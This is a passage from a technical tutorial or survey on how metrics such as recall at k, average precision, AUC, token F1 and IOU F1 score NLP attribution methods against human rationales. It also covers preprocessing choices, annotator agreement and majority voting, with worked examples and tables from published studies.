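When $k=R$, the number of rationale tokens, the chance levels of precision and recall at k both equal the rationale share, and short texts need no correction. The example's recall at 3 is 0.33 and its chance level is 0.30, so the attribution is barely better than random by this metric, although its AUC was 0.76. A random ranking of the ten tokens has at least one hit in its top three 71% of the time.

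The table compares the two choices of $k$ for the example and for texts of roughly the average sizes in Atanasova and colleagues' test sets.

| Text | Tokens | Rationale tokens | Chance recall, k = 5 | Highest possible recall, k = 5 | Chance recall, k = R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example sentence | 10 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| e-SNLI sentence pair | 27 | 5 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Tweet | 20 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
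| Film review | 835 | 56 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A recall at 5 of 0.50 is exactly chance level for the example sentence but the highest possible score for the tweet, so averages over texts of mixed lengths are hard to interpret. Dividing the hits by the smaller of $k$ and $R$ would make the maximum 1 for every text, but the chance levels would still differ.

Setting $k=R$ also makes the maximum recall 1 for every text, but it raises the minimum above 0 when more than half of the tokens are rationale tokens. Suppose a translation has twelve words and eight of them are wrong. The worst possible ranking puts the four correct words first, but the top eight still include four errors, so recall is 0.50. The translations from Nepali had about this error rate. Attention's recall on them was 0.74, compared with a minimum near 0.5 and a chance level of about 0.66.

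Fomicheva and colleagues' random baselines can be used to check whether recall at chance level matches the error rate. In an appendix that covers all sentences with at least one error, random scores had a recall of 0.25 for Romanian, 0.31 for Estonian and 0.64 for Nepali, close to the error rates of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.65. In the main results, which cover only poor translations, the random baseline did better than it should have. Its recall for Estonian was 0.46, although the error rate was 0.36, and a baseline that is too high can make a technique look worse than it is.

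They excluded sentences in which every word is wrong or every word is right, reasoning that the metrics are undefined there. AUC is undefined in both cases, but recall with $k=R$ is undefined only for sentences without errors. A sentence made up entirely of errors always has a recall of 1, so including it would raise the average whatever the quality of the attribution.

### What a cut-off leaves out

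Recall at k doesn't depend on the order of the tokens within the selection or below the cut-off. In the example, "wonderful" could fall from first to third place, and recall at 3 would still be 1/3. If "truly" and "acting" fell from ranks 4 and 6 to the last two places, AUC would drop from 0.76 to 0.33, but recall at 3 would stay the same.

Small differences in score near the cut-off can change recall at k substantially. "Truly" has a score of 0.40 and misses the top three because "but" has 0.45. If the two swapped places, recall at 3 would rise from 1/3 to 2/3, while AUC would rise by only 1/21. Averaging over many texts reduces this noise. For a single short text, recall with $k=R$ has only $R+1$ possible values, too few to support any conclusion about that text.

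Ties at the cut-off are also a problem, particularly for LIME. If only "wonderful" has a positive score and the other nine tokens have zero, the top three are "wonderful" and two tokens that depend on how the software breaks ties. If it takes tied tokens from the start of the sentence, it adds "The" and "plot", and recall is 1/3. If it sorts in ascending order and then reverses the list, it may take them from the end, adding "truly" and "is", and recall is 2/3. Breaking ties at random gives an average recall of 0.48 and is the fairest of the three methods, because the result doesn't depend on where in a sentence annotators tend to mark their rationales.

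With $k=R$, recall at k tends to agree with average precision when average precision and AUC disagree, since recall at k and average precision both depend mostly on the top of the ranking. On the 50 business reviews, for a classifier trained without human rationales, Ferreira and colleagues found almost the same AUC for attention (51.9) and input times gradient (51.5). But input times gradient scored higher on average precision (31.1 to 28.5) and recall at k (26.3 to 23.2). Attention's recall was probably slightly below chance, even though its AUC was slightly above. The gap between the two techniques is about the size of the variation between training runs, so this comparison is better evidence about the metrics than about the techniques.

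### Accuracy at top 1

The strictest cut-off keeps only the highest-scored token. Accuracy at top 1 is the proportion of texts in which that token is in the rationale, which is the same as precision at 1 averaged over texts. Its chance level is the average rationale share. Its maximum is 1 however long the rationales are, whereas recall at 1 can't exceed $1/R$. The example scores 1 because its highest-scored token, "wonderful", is in the rationale.

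An attribution can reliably find one obvious reason and be mediocre at finding the rest. For translations from Romanian, Fomicheva and colleagues report an accuracy at top 1 of 0.84 for integrated gradients and 0.80 for attention, but attention had the higher AUC (0.79 against 0.75). Accuracy at top 1 is a noisy estimate because each text contributes only a 0 or a 1. The comparison used at most 438 sentences, so the gap of 0.04 is a difference of about 18 sentences. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead of integrated gradients could be due to chance.

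The Estonian results also need rechecking, because the random baseline's 65%, which made attention's 52% seem poor, looks anomalous. Only 36% of the words were errors, and a uniformly random ranking should score about that. In the appendix, the random baseline scored 0.33 or 0.34 and attention scored 0.58 or 0.45, depending on the kind of quality score the model had learned to predict. So attention probably did better than chance at picking the top word.

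### Token F1 and the overlap of spans

Researchers often report F1 for attributions too, after using the scores to select tokens. The Python library ferret, which evaluates explanations, does this by keeping the top $k$ tokens. With $h$ hits, token F1 is $2h/(k+R)$. The table gives token F1 for the example at several cut-offs.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
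| Rationale tokens selected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Selecting the whole sentence gives a higher F1 than selecting the correct number of tokens. A fixed $k$ also limits F1 when rationales are long. For example, selecting five tokens from the film review with 56 rationale tokens gives an F1 of at most 0.16. Tuning $k$ on the evaluation texts doesn't solve this, since the tuned value partly reflects how much the annotators marked.

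To combine texts, the library can either average the F1 of each text or add up the hits and selections of all texts and compute F1 once. The second method, pooling, gives long rationales most of the weight. If the example sentence has 1 hit out of 3 and a review has 28 out of 56, with $k=R$ in both, the average is 0.42 but the pooled score is 0.49.

Another score divides the number of tokens shared by the selection and the human rationale by the number of tokens in their union. The top three tokens share one token with the rationale, and the union has five, so the score is 0.20. For a single text, this adds nothing to token F1 because either score can be computed from the other. If the ratio is $J$, then F1 is $2J/(1+J)$, or 0.33 here.

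The IOU F1 in ERASER is a different metric from the library's "token IOU". DeYoung and colleagues compute intersection over union (IOU) for pairs of spans and count a pair as a match if the ratio is above 0.5, because they thought that requiring exact matches was too harsh. They then compute F1 from the number of matching spans. Token IOU compares whole selections without a threshold, so its values are not comparable with ERASER's.

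In the example, the human spans are "acting" and "truly wonderful". If each unbroken run of selected tokens counts as one span, the top three tokens form the spans "thin but" and "wonderful". "Wonderful" covers one of the two tokens in "truly wonderful", so their IOU is exactly 0.5. That isn't above the threshold, so IOU F1 is 0. If an implementation counts 0.5 as a match, one of the two predicted spans matches one of the two human spans, and IOU F1 is 0.50.

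Errors that join spans can lower IOU F1 even more. Adding the intervening "is" to a perfect selection of "acting", "truly" and "wonderful" produces a single four-token span whose best ratio with a human span is again 0.5. IOU F1 falls from 1 to 0, while token F1 falls only from 1 to 0.86. Attributions are vulnerable to this because most techniques don't make neighbouring tokens score alike, so a top-$k$ selection tends to consist of scattered short spans. IOU F1 is better suited to models that extract phrases.

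Muscato and colleagues consider the reliance on fixed thresholds a weakness of these scores, and their results on HateXplain show that two metrics can rank the same models in opposite order. They trained two versions of one kind of model, one that learned from the tokens most annotators had marked and one that learned from the tokens any annotator had marked. Token F1 was similar, at 0.504 for the majority version and 0.534 for the other. The majority version had a much lower IOU F1 (0.141 against 0.495) but a much higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.745 against 0.239). Each figure comes from a single random seed. The gap in IOU F1 may largely be a threshold effect, since a small improvement in overlap can move many texts past 0.5 at once. The reversal in the area under the precision-recall curve is harder to explain.

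### When a cut-off is the right choice

A fixed cut-off makes sense when it corresponds to something a person will see. For example, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve* (2024) concerns software that suggests medical codes for a patient's records. Healthcare professionals must find the evidence for each code in long documents, and highlighted words can lead them to the right passage. If the software highlights ten words, the order of the thousands of other words doesn't matter, so $k$ should be 10.

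The choice between recall and precision depends on which kind of error does more harm. Recall is the better measure for a reviewer who needs all the evidence, because it falls when relevant words are not highlighted. Precision matters more when false highlights waste the reviewer's time. If one good highlight is enough to find the passage, it is more useful to count the documents in which at least one of the ten words is a rationale token.

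Setting $k=R$ doesn't correspond to any real display, because the number of words an annotator would mark in a new document isn't known in advance. The score at $k=R$ is still a reasonable summary for comparing techniques on texts whose rationales vary in length, and it is easier to explain than average precision.

If there is no reason to prefer one $k$, recall can be averaged over every $k$ from 1 to $N$, but for any given text this average is AUC on a different scale. A rationale token at rank $r$ is inside the selection for $N-r+1$ of the $N$ cut-offs, so the average, like AUC, depends only on the mean rank of the rationale tokens.

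## Choices that change the score before any metric is applied

The calculations so far started with one score per token, but attribution techniques rarely produce such a list directly. Researchers must first decide how to treat negative scores, how to combine the scores for pieces of a word, which tokens to rank and how to average over texts. These decisions can change a metric's value more than switching to another attribution technique would.

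### Negative scores and the output to explain

In the example sentence, "thin" scored 0.60 and "but" scored 0.45. Suppose these were the absolute values of −0.60 and −0.45, which the technique gave the two words because they count against the positive label. Ranking by signed score would move them to the bottom, and the rationale tokens would move up to ranks 1, 2 and 4.

| Ranking | AUC | AP | Recall at 3 |
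|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute value | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| By signed value | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The absolute value of an attribution shows how much a token mattered, while the signed value shows how much it supported the label. Annotators mark reasons for a label, so signed scores match their task more closely. Ferreira and colleagues took absolute values for their two signed techniques, input times gradient and DecompX with the classification head. This makes the scores more comparable to attention, which can't be negative, but it may have lowered their agreement with annotators on reviews with mixed opinions.

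The sign also depends on which output the technique explains. Suppose a binary classifier mislabels the example as negative, and the technique explains that prediction. The scores roughly change sign, and AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.05, because the human rationale still supports "positive". If this happens in one text out of ten, the mean AUC drops to 0.86. Explaining the correct label's score avoids the problem.

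Some researchers explain the classifier's loss instead, which normally falls as the correct label becomes more probable. Supporting tokens then get negative scores unless someone flips the sign. Zaman and Belinkov, whose formula for the loss omits the usual minus sign, compared the two outputs on e-SNLI. Occlusion scores a word by how much the output changes when a blank replaces it. Its AP was 0.547 with the top label's score and 0.476 with the loss. A reversed ranking would probably have scored below the chance level of about 0.28, so the sign seems to have been right.

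The sign of the attributions also matters in quality estimation. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which teams had to find the wrong words in translations. The organisers' LIME baseline explained a model that gave better translations higher scores, so they inverted the attributions to make high values mark errors. For translations from Estonian, the baseline's AUC was 0.62, and without the inversion it would have been 0.38. Attributions for a model that predicts how many words need correcting don't need inverting, because the model's output rises with the number of errors.

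### From embedding components to words

Gradient methods score every component of a token's embedding. The mean and the sum of these scores rank tokens the same way, since all embeddings have the same number of components. The norm (the square root of the sum of squares) can rank them very differently, because squaring removes the sign of each score. If a token has two components with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the sum and its absolute value are both 0, but the norm is 0.71.

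The next table gives AP values that Zaman and Belinkov found on e-SNLI when they explained the top label's score.

| Technique | Mean | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.395 | 0.651 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.633 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.413 | 0.653 |
| Saliency (absolute gradient) | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Embedding alone | 0.230 | 0.437 |

The four gradient techniques score within 0.02 of each other with the norm, but up to 0.26 apart with the mean. A paper that used the mean for one technique and the norm for another could report a large difference between techniques that came only from this choice.

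Guided backpropagation shows this most clearly. It changes how gradients pass through the ReLU activation function, which BERT doesn't use in its layers. It should therefore give the same gradients as saliency, and their results with the norm are identical. The gap between 0.413 and 0.653 in the other column then comes entirely from taking absolute values. The last row uses no gradient or model output, yet the norm of the embedding agrees with the human rationales better than input times gradient does with the mean.

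For input times gradient, Ferreira and colleagues summed the components and then took the absolute value. This may be one reason the technique scored near chance on SST, although nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the norm.

Another step is needed when annotators mark whole words but the model splits words into pieces. Suppose it splits "wonderful" into "wonder", with a score of 0.20, and "ful", with a score of 0.90. The other words keep their original positive scores.

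| Treatment of the two pieces | AUC | AP | Recall at k = R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest piece, or the sum | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mean of the pieces | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| First piece only | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Each piece ranked separately | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In the last row, both pieces count as rationale tokens, so $R$ is 4 and a word that the model splits carries more weight than one it leaves whole. Fomicheva and colleagues gave each word the highest score among its pieces. In the Eval4NLP competition, a team from Charles University used only the first piece's score, which in this example lowers AP from well above the chance level of 0.45 to slightly below it.

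The order of operations matters when the scores of a word's pieces have different signs. If the scores are −0.8 and 0.1, taking the maximum and then the absolute value gives 0.1, while the reverse order gives 0.8.

Taking the highest piece also favours words with many pieces. If every piece has an independent random score, a word with $m$ pieces outranks a one-piece word with probability $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.67 for two pieces and 0.75 for three. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, summing raises the probability for two pieces to 0.83, while taking the mean or the first piece keeps it at 0.5. Models tend to split rare words, so the bias can raise the score if annotators tend to mark rare words.

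Something other than the bias probably raised the random baseline's AUC in Fomicheva and colleagues' main results, because the random baseline in their appendix has an AUC of 0.50 in all three languages.

### Which tokens enter the ranking

BERT-style models add an opening and a closing token to each text, and annotators can't mark either one. If both tokens stay in the example and get the two lowest scores, AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.81 and AP stays at 0.67. If they get the two highest scores, AUC falls to 0.59 and AP to 0.35. Attention often puts a lot of weight on these tokens, so leaving them in tends to lower its results more than those of other techniques. Removing the first and last positions solves the problem for single texts, but sentence pairs have another separator in the middle that also needs to be removed.

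Punctuation has a smaller effect of the same kind. If the example ends with a full stop, AUC is 0.79 when the full stop ranks last and 0.67 when it ranks first. Unlike the added tokens, punctuation can be part of a human rationale, since people who underline a whole clause usually include its commas. Removing punctuation can therefore change the rationale as well as the ranking.

A quality estimation model reads the source sentence and the translation, and its attribution covers both. Fomicheva and colleagues ranked only the words of the translation. The Eval4NLP organisers had annotators mark both sentences and scored each one separately. If the words of both sentences were ranked together, an attribution would also score higher for favouring whichever sentence has the larger share of its words marked as rationale.

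Long texts may not fit into the model. Ferreira and colleagues cut theirs at 1,024 tokens. Suppose a longer review has 60 rationale tokens, 20 of them after the cut. If the evaluation ignores those 20, a perfect attribution has a recall of 1 with $k=R$. If it counts them as missed, the highest possible recall is 0.67.

### Tied scores

An attribution that gives every token of the example the same score has an AUC of 0.5 but an AP of only 0.30, because scikit-learn computes precision once for all tied tokens. Adding a tiny random number to each score would raise the expected AP to the chance level of 0.45 without adding any information. The effect is almost as large for the sparse attribution that scores only "wonderful" above zero. Its AP is 0.53 with the ties left in and averages 0.67 when they are broken at random, which matches the AP of the full attribution in the original table. Breaking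 the ties at random does not change its expected AUC of 0.67.

Ties come from sparse techniques, from replacing negative scores with zero, and from giving a zero to every token after a cut.

### Averaging over texts

Suppose one text has a rationale token with a score of 0.9 and a non-rationale token with a score of 0.8, and in a second text these scores are 0.3 and 0.1. Each text has an AUC of 1, so the mean AUC is 1. Pooling the four tokens into one ranking adds two comparisons between texts, and in one of them the rationale token at 0.3 ranks below the non-rationale token at 0.8. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.75, and the pooled AP is 0.83.

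Pooling can also make an attribution look better than it is. For example, uniform attention gives each token a weight of 0.10 in a text of ten tokens and 0.01 in a text of a hundred. If five tokens in the short text and ten in the long one are rationale tokens, the pooled AUC is 0.64. But all tokens within a text have the same weight, so the mean of the per-text AUCs is 0.5. The pooled score is higher only because the short text has both larger weights and a larger share of rationale tokens.

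Rescaling the attribution scores within each text, for example to run from 0 to 1, changes a metric computed on the pooled tokens of all texts but not the mean of the metric computed on each text separately. The Eval4NLP organisers didn't ask teams to rescale their scores, since only the ranking within a sentence mattered.

The organisers saw a weakness in comparing means, which don't show how often one system beats another on individual texts. If a technique has AUCs of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 on three texts and a rival has 0.7 on all three, the rival has the higher mean (0.7 against 0.6) but loses on two of the three texts. They planned to use the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from such pairwise wins.

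### Texts that have to be left out

AP, like recall with $k=R$, is undefined for a text with no rationale tokens and always 1 if every token is a rationale token. Researchers therefore have to exclude such texts, as they do for AUC.

These exclusions can remove a large part of a dataset. In the Eval4NLP test set, annotators marked errors only in translations they considered less than perfect. That left 718 of 1,000 sentences translated from Estonian, 665 of 1,000 from Romanian, 1,061 of 1,180 from Russian and 911 of 1,410 from German. If the software returned zero for the sentences without errors and they stayed in the average, a mean AP of 0.60 on the 718 Estonian sentences would become 0.43 on all 1,000.

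If texts with no human-marked words are excluded, the reported score doesn't measure how the attribution behaves on them. An attribution still ranks some word first in a perfect translation. Fomicheva and colleagues found that the top-ranked words tend to be common ones when the model predicts high quality. Someone using the highlights to look for errors would still see these words highlighted.

Stricter filters also change the score. In the same study, attention had an AP of 0.73 on 438 poor translations from Romanian, but 0.65 on all 714 with at least one error. The random baseline was also higher on the poor translations, at 0.48 compared with 0.38, so attention's lead over chance hardly changed. A reader who saw only the two AP values might think that attention had worked better on the poor translations.

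Running time can also limit which texts are scored. Ferreira and colleagues limited their 50 business reviews to about 150 tokens so that every technique would run. They couldn't apply ALTI and DecompX to the long film reviews, so an average over datasets would cover different texts for different techniques.

### Settings chosen with human labels

Fomicheva and colleagues attributed the output to the model's internal vectors at each layer, since a word's embedding alone can't show whether the word is a correct translation. They chose a layer on development data and reported its test score. With integrated gradients, attributions at layers 9 to 11 best matched the marked errors.

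They present the approach as a way to find errors without word-level training data. The model was trained without word-level labels, but they used such labels to choose the layer. Picking one of twelve layers takes far fewer labels than training a classifier to find errors. Still, the score isn't available for a language pair with no annotated sentences unless the best layer carries over from another pair. Their results suggest that it might, since the same layers did best in all three languages.

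Choosing the layer on separate data prevents the choice from inflating the test score through noise. Picking the best of twelve equally good layers on the test data would raise the score by about 1.6 standard errors on average if the layers' errors were independent. The increase is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers behave alike.

If the aim is to learn whether the model relies on translation errors, choosing the layer where attributions agree best with those errors favours the answer yes, even when using a separate development set. It would be better to fix the layer in advance or to report results for all layers.

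Less visible settings can also be tuned on human labels. Zaman and Belinkov compared AP on validation data to choose between 50, 75 and 100 steps for integrated gradients. They chose 50 in all but one configuration, although more steps approximate the intended quantity more closely. For LIME, they used the library default of 50 altered copies per text. That is few for estimating about 27 coefficients, roughly one for each token in an average e-SNLI pair, and may have contributed to LIME's low score.

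### Library defaults and what to report

ferret has two settings that affect its area under the precision-recall curve before any calculation. One removes the first and last tokens, and the other, judging by its name, keeps only positive scores. When the library displays attributions in a table, it hides the first and last tokens by default, so a user can't tell from the table alone whether they counted in the evaluation. It expects the human rationale as a list with a 0 or 1 for every token, which leaves the user to decide how a mark on a word applies to its pieces.

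For F1 and token overlap, *ferret* (2022), the paper that introduced the library, describes selecting the top $K$ tokens with a positive influence. $K$ is another setting that comes from human labels, since it is the average length of the dataset's human rationales. In the example, with $K=5$ and negative scores for "thin" and "but", the selection contains all three rationale tokens, and token F1 is 0.75. Selecting by absolute value would give 0.50.

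scikit-learn offers several ways to average AP, including one that scores each sample separately, but it ignores the choice if the labels form a single list of zeros and ones. Someone who joins all texts into one list therefore gets a pooled score whichever option they select. Padding the texts to equal length and using the per-sample option would count the padding as other tokens. It is simpler to call the function once per text and average the results.

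For its scores to be comparable with those of other studies, a paper needs to report:

- the output explained (a probability, a logit or the loss, and for which label) and the treatment of negative scores
- the layer, and how the evaluation combined attention heads, embedding components and word pieces, in order
- the tokens left out of the ranking, and what happened to text beyond the model's limit
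- the value of $k$, the rule for ties, and the function and library version that computed AP
- whether the score is pooled or averaged over texts, how many texts it covers, and why others were excluded
- every setting chosen by comparison with human rationales, and the data used to choose it
- the score of random attributions that went through all the same steps

The random attributions should start as one random number per word piece, or per embedding component for a gradient technique, so that the baseline includes any advantage long words gain from the combining steps. Publishing the raw scores for each text would be even better, because other researchers could then apply their own choices without rerunning the model.

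## How good human rationales are as a standard

The calculations so far have treated the human rationale as the correct answer, so an accurate attribution can lose points if annotators leave out real evidence or mark words that had nothing to do with the label. A score's usefulness therefore depends on what the annotators marked and whether other people would have marked the same words.

### What the marked tokens represent

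An annotator may mark just enough evidence to justify the label, all the evidence in the text, or the words that make the best case for a decision already made. The last is hard to rule out because, as Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) point out in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, annotators typically receive the label with the text, so they are defending someone else's decision. People also explain with an audience in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a theory by Malle in which explaining involves managing the impression one makes as well as assembling information.

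Marks also leave out how the evidence leads to the label, so Tan (2021) argues in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that marked evidence doesn't explain the label. In the e-SNLI pair about the stick, readers have to infer that someone holding a stick isn't empty-handed.

DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from comprehensive rationales, which contain all of it. (The faithfulness tests called sufficiency and comprehensiveness are different, and measure how a model reacts.) The original annotators of the Movies dataset did not always mark all the evidence, and DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete rationales for a fifth of the dataset. Other datasets also differ in how much they asked annotators to mark. According to a table of datasets from Utrecht University, one project asked for all the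 words indicating the sentiment of a Yelp review, while another asked for two or three sentences from a web page that supported the annotator's decision.

Suppose a film review of 835 tokens contains 112 tokens of evidence, and the annotator marks only a random half of them. An ideal attribution ranks all 112 above everything else, but it can't separate the 56 marked tokens from the 56 unmarked ones. In its top 112, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.50, because the unmarked evidence tokens count as errors. AP is about 0.52 on average, and recall with $k=R$ is 0.50. AUC is still 0.96, because the unmarked evidence is a small part of the 779 unmarked tokens. When rationales are incomplete, a low AP is therefore weak evidence against an attribution.

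Annotation rules can also restrict where rationale tokens appear. For neutral pairs in e-SNLI, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. A classifier may need both sentences to recognise a neutral pair, but any token of the first sentence that an attribution ranks highly will count as an error.

### How far annotators agree

Two people who each mark 10 of 100 tokens will treat most tokens alike even if they mark at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

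$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of tokens on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. If both people mark six of the same tokens, they agree on 92 tokens, those six plus the 86 that neither marked. By chance they would agree on $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$ of the tokens, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56.

DeYoung and colleagues report the following agreement for six of their seven datasets.

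| Dataset | Task | Kappa | Annotators per text | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.62 | 3 | 199 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 0.62 | 2 | 100 |
| Movies | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.71 | 2 | 96 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.73 | 2 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 0.74 | 3 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | Checking claims against sources | 0.85 | 2 | 24 |

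They call this substantial agreement or better, but the figures are less reassuring than they look because the highest covers only 24 texts. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team did the extra marking, and they presumably understood the task better than a typical crowd worker.

For BoolQ, Movies and e-SNLI, the figures compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own marks, which inflates kappa. Three people who each mark a quarter of the tokens at random would have a kappa of zero with each other but about 0.43 with their own majority. On Movies, annotators had an average recall of 0.99 against the majority and a precision of 0.69. This would happen if "majority" meant that both annotators had marked the token, since each person's recall would then be 1. In that case, the F1 between the two annotators would be at most about 0.69, not the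 0.80 in the results.

A larger experiment found much lower agreement. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, recruited 332 people to work on the same ten film reviews. Most first labeled each review as positive or negative and then marked the words that supported their label. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of annotators. Alpha was at least 0.8 for the labels on every review and 1.0 on six of them, but it averaged only about 0.3 for the rationales, even among people with the same instructions and interface. Participants agreed on a few words in each review, such as "worst" and "bad", and disagreed about many others.

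### How instructions and interfaces change the marks

Sullivan and colleagues found that the method of selecting words affected how many words people marked more than the wording of the instructions did. Across six sets of instructions, the median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, and the differences were not significant. In a later round, the median was 14.2% for people who could drag across several words at once and 5.7% for people who had to click each word. For people who had to click, it fell to 4.5% when the instructions asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

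In a review containing the phrase "worst movie I have seen", every participant in these three conditions marked "worst". Half of those who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with one in 18 of those who had to click and were asked only for words. Adjectives made up 17% of the words marked by dragging and 37% of those marked by clicking. A technique that gives high scores to adjectives would therefore agree better with the clicked rationales, even though the model and reviews were the same.

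Some participants also marked evidence for the label they had not chosen, such as "thin" in the sentence about the wonderful acting. These marks covered about 4% of the words. With marks for both labels, researchers could check whether negative scores fall on the right words, instead of counting "thin" as an error. But marking words for one label took about 2.5 times as long as labeling alone, and marking words for both took about 3.8 times as long. In two of the conditions, about three quarters of participants also marked at least one word for both labels. For example, "not very interesting" supports a negative label, while "interesting" alone supports a positive one.

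Instructions affect rationales more when they define what counts as important. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave crowd workers seven versions of the task on 100 film review sentences. Workers marked 21% of the words when asked to find words whose removal would lower their confidence in the label, and 45% when shown sample annotations that covered whole phrases.

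The choice of workers matters too. Among workers with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the submissions for CoS-E had no marks, although the instructions warned that unmarked work would be rejected. Among those above 95%, the share fell to 1.7%, but some of them marked only the first word or mostly punctuation. Chiang and Lee eventually selected workers by hand.

### What models do with human rationales

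Another way to examine human rationales is to give them to a model in place of the full text. Carton, Rathore and Tan did this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), using six datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests, LSTMs (an older type of neural network) and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT). They measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the rationales for each model.

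Human rationales often did poorly. RoBERTa was the most accurate model overall, but in five of the six datasets the rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. Removing them lowered RoBERTa's probability by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average.

Some failures came from the annotators. For a claim about when the album *No Way Out* came out, the rationale left out the album's title, and the model's confidence in its prediction fell sharply. In a comment with two personal insults, the annotator marked only one, and removing it had almost no effect because the other remained. Other failures came from the model. A person can see from "sits" and "laying" alone that two sentences contradict each other, but the classifier hadn't learned this.

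The raw numbers also depend on what the model predicts from an empty text. Suppose a classifier gives the label a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.80 with only the rationale, 0.75 without the rationale, and 0.70 with no text at all. A fall of 0.10 with only the rationale seems small, but the largest fall possible here is about 0.20. Carton and colleagues therefore divide by the fall for the empty text:

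$$\text{normalised sufficiency}=1-\frac{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{rationale}}}{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{empty}}}\qquad \text{normalised comprehensiveness}=\frac{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{rest}}}{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{empty}}}$$

Both values are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the example, they are 0.50 and 0.75. Normalisation matters most for WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. Comments without an attack have empty or nearly empty rationales, which seemed highly sufficient only because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default. After normalisation, their sufficiency was far lower.

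A low score could also mean that the model handles fragments badly because it has only seen whole texts. To test this, Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy on full texts with its accuracy on rationales alone, with and without training on such fragments. In four of the six datasets, at least one version that read only rationales was more accurate than the version that read the full text. Human rationales worked well by this measure for FEVER, MultiRC and Movies, had mixed results for e-SNLI, and worked poorly for SST and WikiAttack. The SST rationales are unusual because an algorithm derived them from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases.

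Their last test, the fidelity curve, measures how both normalised scores change as a rationale shrinks. They moved a random 5% of the tokens out of the rationale, then 10%, and so on, and recalculated the scores each time. The shapes of the two curves indicate what kind of tokens the rationale contains.

| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Quickly | Redundant: several tokens each support the label |
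| Quickly | Slowly | Dependent: tokens only work in combination |
| Slowly | Slowly | Many tokens are irrelevant |
| Quickly | Quickly | Brief: few tokens to spare |

If a rationale's tokens are redundant, it can lose some and still support the label. But the model can predict the label from any token moved to the rest of the text, so comprehensiveness falls quickly. Movies, SST and WikiAttack had this pattern. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the tokens depended on each other, as "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" do. In FEVER, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness curves both fell quickly. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant tokens in the discussion section, but to brevity in their key for interpreting the curves.

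Redundant evidence can lower the plausibility scores of a faithful attribution. If a review praises a film five times and the classifier relies on one of those phrases, a faithful attribution will give the other four low scores. When annotators have correctly marked all five, this lowers the attribution's AUC, average precision and recall.

### What majority voting discards

When several annotators mark each text, researchers usually keep the tokens that most annotators marked. Suppose that in the sentence about the acting, three annotators marked "wonderful", two marked "truly" and one marked "acting". The scores for the attribution from the earlier calculations then depend on how many marks a token needs to be kept.

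| A token counts if marked by | Rationale tokens | AUC | AP | Recall at k = R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | acting, truly, wonderful | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| At least two | truly, wonderful | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| All three | wonderful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Majority voting treats "acting", which one annotator marked, the same as "is", which none did. It is also unstable with few annotators. If a third of all people would mark a word, a majority of a random panel of three will mark it 26% of the time. Sullivan and colleagues compared how often participants marked each word under different instructions. The correlations were around 0.6 for groups of three but above 0.9 for groups of 18.

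The alternative is a soft rationale, which gives each token a value reflecting how many annotators marked it. Muscato and colleagues tested soft rationales on hate speech in 2026. The English dataset, HateXplain, has three annotators per post and an alpha of 0.49 for rationales. The Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, two expert annotators, and an alpha of 0.62. They trained classifiers to match their attention to the majority rationale, all tokens that at least one annotator had marked, randomly sampled tokens, or soft rationales. The next table gives token F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for one training method. The last row shows the better of its two soft versions.

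| Marks used in training | HateXplain F1 | HateXplain AUPRC | HateBRXplain F1 | HateBRXplain AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Anyone | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random tokens | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
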